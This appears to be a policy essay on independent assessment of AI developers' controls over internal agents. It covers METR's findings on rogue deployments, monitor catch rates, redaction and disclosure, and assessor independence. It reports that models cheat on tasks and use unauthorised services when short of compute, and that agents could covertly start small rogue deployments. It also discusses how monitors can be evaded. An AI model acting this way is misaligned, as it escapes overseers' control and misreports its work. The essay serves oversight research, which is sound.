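METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The same evidence supports both conclusions because starting a small deployment requires very different skills from evading investigators or resisting a shutdown.

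An agent would need little to start operating covertly on a small scale. According to 80,000 Hours, an agent could obtain roughly as much computing power as the employee it worked for, set up machines to run more agents, and hide this from casual oversight. At Anthropic, Rein found that an agent might gain unmonitored use of enough computing power to run about one copy of a frontier model.

To grow and survive, a rogue deployment would have to keep its credentials working, coordinate its copies and leave transcripts, billing records and network logs that agreed with one another. One bad mistake could expose it. The benchmarks suggested that agents would make such mistakes. They did well when they could try something, see a score and try again, and badly when a failed attempt set them back. In one test that 80,000 Hours describes, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to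 make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four runs. Making money honestly differs from hiding from investigators, but both require judgement over several days without a running score.

METR had a mundane motive in mind. An agent that runs short of computing power may take more to finish its task. METR gave Opus 4.6 a task that required it to use a particular older model, through an account that turned out to have no credit. The agent noted that only its answers would be scored, found someone offering a free model online, and used that. On a hard enough version of one programming task, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts.

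METR gave little weight to benchmarks designed to measure bad intentions, or to staged demonstrations of misalignment. It relied more on what agents did when they got stuck on real work or difficult tests. That was sensible, given how often models recognise a staged scenario, but the resulting evidence covers motives that agents often act on. A model that was patient and rarely acted on its aim would leave few incidents to collect, so METR's failure to find an attempt to seize long-term power is weaker evidence about such a model.

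In assessing opportunity, METR thought current models would find it very hard to disable or fool Anthropic's monitors, even though Rein did so with modest effort. Rein succeeded because he could plan in private. METR says the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes and brainstorming. An internal agent has to do most of its planning in text that a monitor can read. METR understood from the companies that their best models, by design, could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, and it checked how well models performed without written reasoning on four benchmarks.

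Part of this relies on the companies' own statements to METR that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. A closer look showed that Anthropic's first answer about training pressure in 2025 was wrong, and METR had no researcher inside the other three companies to check their answers in the same way.

### What the four-company verdict leaves open

METR spent time inside only Anthropic, so its verdict on Google, Meta and OpenAI involves some extrapolation. This is safer for the claim that a small deployment could start than for the claim that a large one would fail. Anthropic's monitoring had several gaps that could let a small deployment start, and it would be surprising if the other companies had none. Whether a large deployment would fail depends partly on the agents, which METR tested at all four companies, and partly on how well each company would investigate,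 which METR had much less chance to see.

The companies also differed in ways that a single verdict can't show. 80,000 Hours reported that, as of May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to model weights. Google planned a similar rule but might not have introduced it, and Meta had no publicly known protection of this kind. An agent that had started a small rogue deployment and then tried to copy the weights would therefore have faced different obstacles depending on the company.

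Both limits in the reassuring half of METR's verdict assume that the company is trying, one through an "active investigation" and the other through a "high-priority effort". After the June alert, OpenAI's responders let the ExploitGym test continue. OpenAI had authorised that test, so the agents in it were not a rogue deployment as METR defines it. But the episode shows that a company can see the first sign of trouble and not start the investigation that METR's verdict depends on.

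Still, the Frontier Risk Report gave an upper limit on what the agents could do at four companies, in terms that later events could prove wrong, which none of the reviews could do. A review of one developer's report is better for finding faults in that developer's reasoning and takes far fewer resources. An assessor with enough staff should probably do both, and use its own evidence to check the parts of the developer's argument that matter most to its conclusion.

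METR planned to repeat the exercise later in 2026 with any willing company. The first round covered agents from February and March, and all four developers have built stronger ones since.

### How long a verdict lasts

METR expected its verdict to weaken within months. Any verdict that relies on agents being too weak has this problem, and a simple calculation shows how soon it can stop holding.

Suppose that hiding a large rogue deployment takes as much skill as a covert task that would take a human expert 200 hours, and that the best agent can manage covert tasks that would take the expert up to 25 hours. The length the agent can manage would have to double three times to reach 200 hours. The verdict therefore lasts a year if that length doubles every four months, or six months if it doubles every two.

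METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Models' ability to do covert work may improve more slowly, because it is harder to train for, but nobody has shown that it does.

The starting point is uncertain too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities of public models are also getting harder to measure. If the agent in the example could actually manage 50 hours, only two doublings would remain, which would take four months at the faster rate. Carrying out and publishing the assessment might take that long. Anthropic's August report lists similar concerns among its limitations, including that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes and that relevant abilities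 may change suddenly with scale.

A verdict that rests on tested controls can last longer than one that rests on a capability argument, because the test can include an attacker stronger than any current agent. If a specialist who knows the whole system spends three weeks failing to reach the weights, a somewhat better agent next quarter will probably fail too. The verdict holds until agents can do what the specialist could, or until someone changes the system. If a control fails, the developer can also repair it and the assessor can retest it. When a capability argument fails, the developer can only withhold the model, restrict it or find a different argument.

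Because the specialist succeeded, METR could not base its judgment of risk mainly on controls in this way, either in its reviews or in its Frontier Risk Report. It repeatedly cited the agents' lack of skill instead.

Some controls also depend on that lack of skill. For example, a monitor that relies on written reasoning could suddenly lose much of its value if the developer adopted a design that lets models think at length without text. A limit on how fast data can leave the building is more reliable, because a more capable agent can't send more through the same connection. An assessor should say which of the controls behind a verdict would still work if agents became more capable.

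### From a catch rate to a level of risk

An assessor can't judge the overall risk from a catch rate alone, even a carefully measured one. The same rate is consistent with very different levels of risk, depending on what an agent would have to do to cause harm.

If a monitor catches 80% of harmful actions and one unnoticed action is enough to do the damage, an attempt has a 20% chance of success. If the agent needs five unnoticed actions in a row, and staff would stop it at the first alarm, the chance is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. This partly explains why METR was fairly relaxed about large rogue deployments but still worried about small ones. The second calculation assumes that the monitor has an independent 80% chance of catching each action. An agent that has found a blind spot can use it five times, and its chance of success is then close to 100%.

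The catch rate also doesn't measure how often agents attempt sabotage. A monitor that catches nothing does no harm if agents never attempt it, but if they make 1,000 serious attempts a year, a monitor that catches 99% still misses about ten. The estimate of how often agents will try is supposed to come from evidence about their motives, which is the weakest evidence of all. Cotra notes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful models would try to undermine human control.

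The last step is to turn a probability into a word such as "low", and the published reports explain little about how this is done. In its March review, METR complained that Anthropic did not say, even roughly, how much or what kind of misaligned behaviour would be incompatible with its claim that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous coherent goals. The overall ratings also lack stated thresholds. One person may call a 1% chance of catastrophe low while another reserves the word for one in 10,000, so the change from "very low" to "low" in August could mean almost any increase in risk.

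Assessors can't calculate the true probability, but they can write a verdict that others could later hold them to. For the company in these examples, it might read: "In March, agents could probably have started a small rogue deployment. We put the chance that such a deployment could have survived a week of active investigation below 5%, mainly because the agents were poor at covert work. We tested the monitoring ourselves but relied on the company's account of its training without checking it. This verdict holds until the end of September or until any agent completes a 50-hour covert task in testing, whichever comes first."

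## Deciding what can be published

An assessor could publish that sample verdict in full without helping anyone attack the company. Publishing the evidence behind it is riskier, because a list of gaps in the monitoring also shows how to evade the monitoring. But readers who see only the verdict have to trust the assessor, much as they once had to trust the developer. The assessor and the developer therefore have to decide how much of the evidence to publish.

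### Good reasons to withhold

The clearest reason to withhold a finding is that it describes a weakness the developer hasn't repaired. This reason lasts only until the repair, so the agreement needs a deadline. Otherwise, a developer could hold back an embarrassing report by leaving the weakness in place. Constantin reports that OpenAI's September principles would give developers time to fix the weaknesses found before publication. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software commonly allow 90 days and then publish whether or not the owner has fixed them.

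Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce warns developers in advance about security vulnerabilities, which must be reproducible, widely agreed to be undesirable, useful to malicious actors and feasible to fix. Most of what Transluce finds is in a separate category, behavioural flaws. A monitor's weakness at recognising subtle sabotage fits neither category well, because it may have no specific fix, but a detailed account of it would still help an agent get past the monitor. The assessor can publish how serious such a weakness is and withhold how to exploit it.

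A monitor's settings, such as its instructions and flagging threshold, stay sensitive for longer because later models may learn about them from training data. The assessor should still say how much the control depends on secrecy, because readers need to know if a monitor would stop working once its instructions leaked.

Protecting trade secrets is usually a weaker reason to withhold evidence about controls. Anthropic gives information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive material, and competitors could use that information, but they would gain little from learning that a monitor caught 40 of 50 staged attempts.

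Transcripts may also contain employees' messages or customers' documents. Removing names is not always enough to protect their privacy. For example, if only two people maintain the filters, attributing a quotation to "an engineer who works on the filters" nearly identifies the speaker. The developer can't simply waive this protection, since the employees and customers would bear the harm.

### What readers need

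Readers need enough information to see how a conclusion could be wrong. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. Her argument applies strongly here, because assessment methods are so unsettled that two competent assessors could disagree about the same evidence. But it doesn't require a developer to publish everything, since many disagreements would be about what a percentage includes or how a test worked, and both are usually safe to describe.

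The table is one reasonable way to sort the evidence.

| Evidence | Publish | Let the assessor summarise | Show only to the assessor or government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of agent actions that monitors read, what the total includes, and the period | The kinds of activity that go unread and what agents could do there | The names of unmonitored tools and services |
| Catch rates | Attempts staged and caught, the type of harm, the false-alarm rate, and what the attacker knew | Why the monitor missed some attempts, in general terms | Attack transcripts and methods that still work |
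| Review times | The median and the slowest tenth, from flag to a person's decision | Whether nights and weekends are slower | Staff rotas and the hours when nobody is on duty |
| Incident counts | Incidents by severity, how much activity staff searched, and how many incidents the monitor missed | What happened in each serious case | Full transcripts and personal data |
| Monitor prompts | What the monitor can see, such as the agent's reasoning | Whether the instructions address the harms in question | The text and the thresholds |
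| Access maps | The number of accounts that can reach model weights | Whether each account needs its access | The map itself |

Figures are often dangerous to publish because of their fine detail. An agent can't tell where to misbehave from a total coverage figure of 87.5%, but it could tell exactly where from separate figures for 40 tools. The denominator is almost always safe to publish, because an attacker gains very little from learning that "99%" refers only to the main coding tool.

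Incident counts also need a denominator, such as the number of transcripts searched. Anthropic's count of break-ins rose from three to four after it found transcripts that its first search had missed, and a developer that never searched could truthfully report no break-ins.

Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a summarised or redacted report and giving the full version to the board, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Even regulators should read an access map only on the developer's premises.

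### From silence to a detailed report

Charnock and colleagues compare four levels of public disclosure.

| Level | What the public learns | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that an assessment took place | Developers are most willing to take part | No public pressure to fix anything |
| A statement that it took place | The developer, purpose and dates | The assessment isn't entirely hidden | Readers may mistake participation for a good result |
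| A summary report | Also the scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations | Less work and less risk of exposing a weakness | Readers can't examine the evidence |
| A detailed report | Also the methods, supporting evidence and unresolved questions | Readers can find errors, and other assessors can learn from it | More work, and longer arguments about redactions |

They recommend a detailed report at least once a quarter. The developer would have a limited time to point out factual errors, but the assessor would keep editorial control. They also warn that a developer may push to leave a near miss out of a summary because it did no harm, even if it revealed an important weakness.

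A detailed report is the right default for controls, but length is a poor measure of detail. A two-page report that states the denominators and test conditions would be more useful than a 60-page description of the monitoring system that omits them.

Charnock and colleagues describe an exit clause under which a developer could block the findings but would still have to let the assessor disclose the purpose and dates of the assessment. The clause might persuade a nervous developer to take part, and readers would at least know that the developer had blocked the findings.

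### Making a redaction credible

A redaction is easier to trust if the developer can make it only on narrow grounds. Charnock and colleagues cite a proposal from Dario Amodei under which a developer could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

"Commercially sensitive" is the weak point in that list, since almost any bad result could drive customers away. A stricter test would be whether the material would help a competitor build something. Material should stay in if the only commercial harm is that readers would think less of the company.

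The assessor also needs to say whether each redaction affects its conclusions. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, Sato, who works there, listed what METR had redacted: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato added that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions. The list was only a few lines long and revealed nothing sensitive.

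An assessor can make such a statement only if it has seen the removed material. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could compare them. An assessor that can't quote evidence may still be able to describe it. In an updated review of the February 2026 report, METR listed the contents of a non-public supplement, including an internal review and results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research.

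Readers who are told only that "this redaction matters" still don't know how much it matters, or in which direction. It would help if assessors gave two levels of confidence, such as "We are 85% confident in this conclusion. On the published evidence alone, we would be 60% confident." Readers would then know how much of the conclusion they were taking on trust.

Finally, the assessor must be free to describe the limits of its access. A developer that can't delete a finding can still prevent one by refusing access to the relevant logs. Apollo Research calls the freedom to explain such limits "meta-transparency" rights and considers it an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI.

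### The terms so far

Terms have varied a great deal, even between assessments at the same company.

| Engagement | What the developer could keep out | What the assessor could say about it |
|---|---|---|
| Sample OpenAI contract clauses, November 2025 | Any publication without OpenAI's written approval; results from unreleased models counted as confidential | The terms themselves were confidential |
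| METR's Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Any non-public information about the company, but not the report as a whole | METR noted redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms | The investigators could describe how significant the redactions were |
| METR's work on research acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |
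| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Non-public information, and all results about internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

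### No veto, but a silent exit

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR sent the companies a draft one week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response, but it did not need their approval of the draft, which some of its earlier agreements had required.

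Before approving its information, a company could leave without anyone announcing that it had taken part. Suppose ten companies undergo an assessment, three get bad results, and two of those three leave unannounced. Readers would see eight reports, one of them bad, and might conclude that 12.5% of companies have a serious problem when the true figure is 30%. If the two exits were public, readers would at least know that two results were missing. The four companies named in METR's report stayed, but readers can't tell from the report whether another company left.

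The unmarked redactions are less worrying because METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR acknowledged that this judgement was subjective and that some interesting supporting details were removed without a mark. It also had a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The report is therefore better evidence about the four companies as a group than about which has the weakest controls.

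### OpenAI's November pilots

The pilots are a clear improvement on OpenAI's 2025 contract clauses. Apollo Research will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use, and whether subversion would be detectable. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, each will include the questions Apollo could not assess.

Apollo Research can publish what employees tell its assessors only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for two weeks, Apollo Research could establish this from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

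The rule is a reasonable way to protect OpenAI from rumours and mistakes. But a request for confirmation may reveal who spoke to the assessors, especially if only a few people knew the information. Apollo Research would do better to look for evidence in the logs first and ask for confirmation only if that fails.

Apollo Research has already publicly described the limits on its access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale think these limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Under the 2025 clauses, outsiders would have had much less information on which to base that criticism.

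Transluce will document its working conditions, including which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious limit. A developer's strongest internal agents often run on such models, so a similar ban in an assessment of controls could keep the most important results out of the published report. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so people with authority will see them even though the public won't. Transluce can also take disputes about redactions to the committee.

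OpenAI says that Goodfire will publish findings as its work progresses.

### When most of the evidence is missing

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tested how well disclosure rules work when a developer makes heavy redactions. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

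METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing the information Anthropic had asked it to remove.

The rules worked in the sense that readers could tell this was not a full account. NPR reports that the conclusions led to calls for new regulation, even without the evidence. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Outside experts are most useful in this situation, because they might notice an interpretation that both groups had missed.

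A redacted report can also sound more certain than the original. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also said the true factor could plausibly be above two.

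METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. An assessor who sees both versions should have the right to say when the public one expresses more confidence than the private one.

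Redaction rights have not prevented METR from publishing reviews that criticise Anthropic's claims about automated research.

An assessment of controls should need to withhold less evidence than the one on research acceleration did. Evidence that a company has sped up its research may reveal how it did so, which is valuable to competitors, but a catch rate or a review time reveals very little of that kind. If a developer cited competition to remove most of the evidence about its monitoring, readers would have good reason to be suspicious.

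### Proving that a log has not changed

An assessor's statement about hidden records still depends on those records being genuine. Cryptography can remove part of this uncertainty. A cryptographic hash is a short code that software calculates from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file changes the code, and there is no known practical way to make a different file with the same code. A developer could use hashes to commit to its logs without showing them to anyone:

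1. At the end of each hour, the logging system combines that hour's log with a long random number and the previous hour's hash, then calculates a new hash from all three.
2. The developer sends the new hash to the assessor, who records when it arrived. The log and the random number stay with the developer. Without the random number, nobody can guess the contents of the log and check the guess against the hash.
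3. Months later, the assessor asks for the log and the random number, and repeats the calculation.

If the hashes match, the log is the one the developer committed to at the time. The developer also can't delete an earlier hour without detection, because every later hash depends on it.

The developer can also commit to a million transcripts at once and later reveal only a few. Software hashes each transcript, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. To prove that a transcript was in the set, the developer supplies it along with about 20 hashes, one for each round of pairing. If the assessor receives the final hash before choosing transcripts at random, the developer can't select flattering ones.

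However, a commitment can't prove that the original record was complete or true. Hashing the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident would have preserved both their gaps and their falsified records. A developer could also commit to one log and keep another that it never mentions.

To test whether the log is complete, the assessor needs separate commitments from systems that record the same activity independently, such as the network and the servers that run the models. If the servers recorded 10,000 sessions and the log contains 9,400, the log is incomplete. This test fails if an agent can alter both the log and the independent records, which is one reason METR argues that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

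### Testing a monitor that the assessor can't see

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the program, using a key that the manufacturer built in. This could help when a developer won't reveal its monitor's instructions and the assessor won't reveal its test transcripts, because the developer could tune the monitor to them:

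1. Both sides inspect a small program that runs the transcripts through the monitor and outputs only the totals. Each side calculates the program's hash.
2. The chip loads the program and signs a statement containing that hash.
3. Both sides check the statement, then send their material in encrypted form so that only the protected program can read it.
4. The program outputs a result, such as "40 of 50 caught", and the chip signs it.

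The signed result shows only that this program produced this figure from the material it received. The developer might have supplied a monitor it doesn't use, and the test transcripts might have been unrealistic. The developer could send the assessor a hash of its working monitor beforehand, but somebody would still have to check inside the company that agents' transcripts go to that monitor. If the program measured coverage instead, it could count only the sessions the developer gave it.

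Both sides also have to trust the chip. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such hardware, sometimes with physical access to the machine, which the developer normally has. The results can leak information too. If an assessor asks for the coverage of all teams and then of all teams but one, the assessor can subtract to find the missing team's figure. The two sides therefore need to agree on the questions as well as the program.

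A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip. It proves mathematically that a figure follows from committed data and reveals nothing else about the data. This is practical for simple counts, but proving that a large AI model produced a certain result takes far more computation than running the model. Like the chip, the proof cannot show whether the developer left data out.

There have been few trials. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried secure hardware with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using a small public model in place of a secret one. A live monitoring system is much larger and changes constantly. The assessments of internal agents described so far have relied on contracts and supervised access.

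### Rewriting a vague assurance

A developer might write: "We monitor our internal agents comprehensively and catch the great majority of harmful behaviour." Under OpenAI's own definition, which Constantin reports, a safety claim should be specific enough for evidence to test it, and should name the risks and conditions it covers along with its assumptions and limits. This assurance does none of that. A better version, with invented figures, might read:

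> "In March, monitors read between 70% and 90% of all actions by our internal agents, including in training and evaluations. The range is wide because the assessor could not examine one service, which accounts for about a fifth of the activity. The assessor staged 50 attempts to copy model weights, all written by an AI model that had not seen our monitor's instructions. The monitor and its filters sent 40 of them to reviewers (95% interval: 67% to 89%). The monitor also flagged 0.5% of harmless transcripts. A specialist who knew the whole system found ways past the monitor within three weeks, and we have not yet repaired all of them. Reviewers reached a decision on half of flagged transcripts within four hours and on 90% within 20 hours. These times come from our own records, which the assessor did not check. We know of 12 serious incidents in March, three of which the monitor missed. We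 removed the monitor's instructions, the attack methods and the name of the unexamined service from the assessor's report. The assessor saw all three and says that removing them does not change its conclusions. These figures apply until 30 September or until we replace the monitor, whichever comes first."

An agent that read this would learn that some activity goes unmonitored and that the monitor has weaknesses, but not where the gaps are or how to exploit the weaknesses. Readers could see that the coverage figure is uncertain and that nobody outside the company has checked the review times. The developer would probably most like to remove the sentence about the specialist. The assessor should insist on keeping it, because it reveals no method and stops readers from taking 80% as the catch rate against a well-informed attacker.

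## Keeping assessors independent and making findings count

When a developer withholds evidence from publication, readers have to trust the assessor's judgement of it. Even an honest assessor's judgement can favour the developer, because a long assessment involves many close calls, such as whether a weakness is serious or a redaction is worth contesting. Suppose a neutral assessor would decide 10 of 20 close calls against the developer, and an assessor who wants to stay on good terms would decide only 7 that way. Each decision would be defensible, but the report as a whole would be too favourable to the developer.

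METR has acknowledged this kind of pressure, writing that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this influenced the design of its Frontier Risk Report exercise and smaller decisions along the way. The silent exit was one result. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. That is a good reason to leave out any claim, but readers can't tell whether METR would have dropped an equally weak claim that flattered a company. METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing an influence that outsiders would have struggled to discover.

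### Where the pressure comes from

Payment is the most obvious threat to an assessor's independence. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would rule out any payment that depends on the findings. A flat fee meets that condition, but the assessor may still hope that the developer will hire it again. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot at OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Assessors that refuse fees need donors, who may own shares in AI companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises AEF-1, the Forum's standard for evaluators, for letting donors keep such stakes undisclosed.

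A stronger remedy is for developers to pay into a common fund whose managers choose the assessor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors wrongly passed far fewer factories, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so central payment alone may not explain the results, and a pollution reading is easier to recheck than a judgement about a monitor. Someone would also have to run the fund, and developers could no longer pick the assessor that knows their systems best.

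The hope of future access may influence assessors more than money does, because they can't do this work without access. Transluce, for example, may be writing up its pilot at OpenAI while it negotiates the follow-up. A developer could reduce this pressure by guaranteeing access for several years and giving its board reasons if it wants to end the arrangement early, but a poor assessor would then be harder to replace. Using several assessors also helps, because a lenient report stands out beside a critical one, but it takes more staff time and lets more people see the developer's secrets.

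Assessors who share an office with a developer's staff can quickly become friends with them. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo warns that auditors who enjoy Friday drinks with the staff will find it difficult to criticise the company. But he also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents, so keeping the two groups apart would make the assessment worse. Rotating the assessor's staff limits friendships but loses people who have learned the systems. It may be less disruptive to have the severity ratings and redactions reviewed by one of the assessor's employees who has never met the developer's staff.

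The prospect of a job with the developer gives an assessor a conflict of interest. AEF-1 includes a question on whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman points out that this misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. One person on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, according to Bak-Coleman, who links to METR's own disclosures. The checklist answer about simultaneous employment was still "No", which was accurate. AEF-1 also has a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which could cover such cases, but it relies on evaluators to recognise their own conflicts. A specific question would be more reliable. The scientific journal *PNAS*, for example, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

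A cooling-off period bars an assessor from certain jobs for a set time after an assessment. OpenAI has included conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols for the pilots. A cooling-off period can protect the developer's secrets by barring assessors from joining a competitor, and it can protect their independence by barring them from joining the developer. An agreement could easily include only the ban on joining a competitor. Either ban is expensive for the people it covers, and a researcher might reasonably turn down a three-week assessment that closed off the best-paid jobs in the field for a year.

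OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part and can screen them for conflicts. It has good reason to look for ties to its rivals, but less reason to object to someone who hopes to work at OpenAI. The assessor should therefore run its own conflict-of-interest check and publish the result.

All these remedies are harder to apply because few people are qualified. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Many people with that experience gained it at an AI developer. If 100 people could assess monitors well and a four-year rule excluded 40 of them, the remaining 60 would have to cover every developer.

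Bak-Coleman reports that on the panels that write US heart associations' medical guidelines, a member with a relevant tie can join the discussion but can't vote on recommendations the tie affects. Similarly, a former OpenAI engineer could help an assessor understand OpenAI's monitor and design attacks on it, while colleagues without ties decide how serious the results are. This works only if the team has enough people without ties to make those decisions.

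### The Forum's conditions and OpenAI's pilots

The table compares the Forum's five conditions with what the assessors and others have reported about the pilots.

| Condition | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|
| No ownership or control by AI developers, no other significant business with them, and no pay that depends on findings | Transluce takes no payment. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
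| Several assessors with different expertise | Four assessors |
| Openness about methods and terms, direct access to the board, and narrow, time-limited redactions | Transluce can go directly to a board committee, but OpenAI can ask it to redact any non-public information |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Transluce lists no such protection among its terms, though OpenAI has no fee to withhold |
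| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Not met |

Goodfire is the hardest assessor to treat as independent. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in Goodfire in 2025. Readers should probably treat Goodfire's work as expert help rather than an independent check. The investment and the reported interest in a purchase don't show that its findings will be biased, and its skills may be very useful to OpenAI.

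Some of the letter's signatories work for METR and Transluce, which would benefit from better access and secure funding. But the first condition also restricts assessors, and is fairly demanding. A large consultancy could fail it if another of its departments sold services to the same developer.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An assessor also depends on employees who will talk openly, and they have more to lose than the assessor does. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three safety researchers. Later reports named them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

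OpenAI said an investigation confirmed that three researchers it dismissed had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). On 9 October, the company added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe the information or what the researchers had done with it.

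In a letter published the day before, the researchers said that working with outside safety organisations was part of their jobs. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him more details. Balesni had worked with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

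More details emerged on 22 October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved messaging app, but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

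Much of both accounts could be true, because an employee whose job includes talking to METR can still break the rules about what to share and how. But OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to judge whether the three broke those rules, or whether dismissal was proportionate. The public evidence linking the dismissals to METR comes largely from Korbak's account, which does not show why OpenAI dismissed the other two.

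Whoever is right, other employees who followed the news would know that contact with outside safety researchers can end in dismissal, but not which contact is safe. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the case had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. An assessor might then hear less from employees and mistake their silence for a lack of problems.

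The approved list of employees in Apollo Research's pilot could add to the problem. According to NPR, the assessors must involve OpenAI even when someone not on the list approaches them. An employee worried about a manager's decision would therefore have to tell the company about the contact first. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in knowing where its secrets go, but it could protect that interest by requiring employees to use a secure channel whose records only a board committee can open.

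Before an assessment starts, the developer should give staff written permission that says which assessors they may talk to, on what subjects and through which channel. It should promise not to punish anyone for a good-faith conversation within those limits. If it later dismisses someone who spoke to an assessor, it should have to explain why to the board committee. A dishonest employee could use this protection as cover for a leak, so it should cover only conversations with named assessors who have signed confidentiality agreements. Assessors should also refuse to use disappearing messages, because a complete record can protect an honest employee as well as the company.

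The law may not fill this gap. California's SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a person inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. It does not list outside assessors as recipients of protected reports.

### From a finding to a decision

Charnock and colleagues recommend that one senior employee responsible for safety be formally accountable for the company's response to assessors' findings, such as a discovery that internal agents can switch off their own monitor. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If these channels fail, particularly serious concerns would go to government.

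A finding can stall first with the executive, who may sincerely consider the flaw minor or want to repair it after the next model is ready. An executive who is also responsible for meeting the release date will be tempted to delay. The assessor and the developer should therefore agree on severity levels and deadlines beforehand. For a flaw that lets agents disable a monitor, the executive might have two working days to restrict the agents or explain in writing why that is unnecessary.

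The Forum wants assessors to have prompt and unfiltered communication with the board, because the executive's staff may soften a finding when they summarise it. For example, "agents can switch off the monitor" may become "opportunities to improve monitoring resilience". Transluce's terms come close to what the Forum wants. Disputes about access, redactions or other conditions go first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, but Transluce can also approach the committee directly.

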